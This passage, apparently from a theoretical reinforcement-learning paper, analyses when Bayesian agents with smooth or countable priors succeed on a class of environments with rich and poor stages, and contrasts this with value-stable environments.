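Ryabko's prediction theorem still holds for this class. Only about log₂ m stages begin in the first m turns, so a suitable countable mixture forecasts their results with a total error of order log m bits. A few unexpected results in a million turns hardly affect the average forecasting error, but in this class a single one can determine the rewards for half of all the turns so far.

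A smooth prior on the same class succeeds. Under this prior, each stage j, from some point on, is rich with probability (log₂ log₂ j)/j, independently of the others. The probability that stages n to 2n − 1 are all poor is then roughly 1/log₂ n. For n = 2, 4, 8 and so on, these probabilities behave like 1, 1/2, 1/3, …. Their sum is infinite, so a sequence drawn from this prior has infinitely many quiet periods with probability 1. Because the stages are independent, even a long run of poor stages doesn't lower the probability that the next one is rich. That probability exceeds 1/j by a growing factor, so the Bayes-optimal policy tests b whenever more than a vanishing share of the stage lies before the deadline, and it succeeds in every environment in C.

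A countable prior also succeeds if it can include environments outside C. One such prior gives positive weight to every sequence in which all stages are rich from some point on, with the weights chosen so that the next stage always has at least a 1/2 chance of being rich. These sequences have only finitely many quiet periods, so they are not in C.

In the environments where the countable priors fail, the best average reward keeps rising and falling with the rich and poor stages. The standard with a deadline allows this, but in Ryabko and Hutter's value-stable environments, the best average reward converges. The counterexample therefore doesn't show whether countable priors can also fail on a learnable class of value-stable environments.
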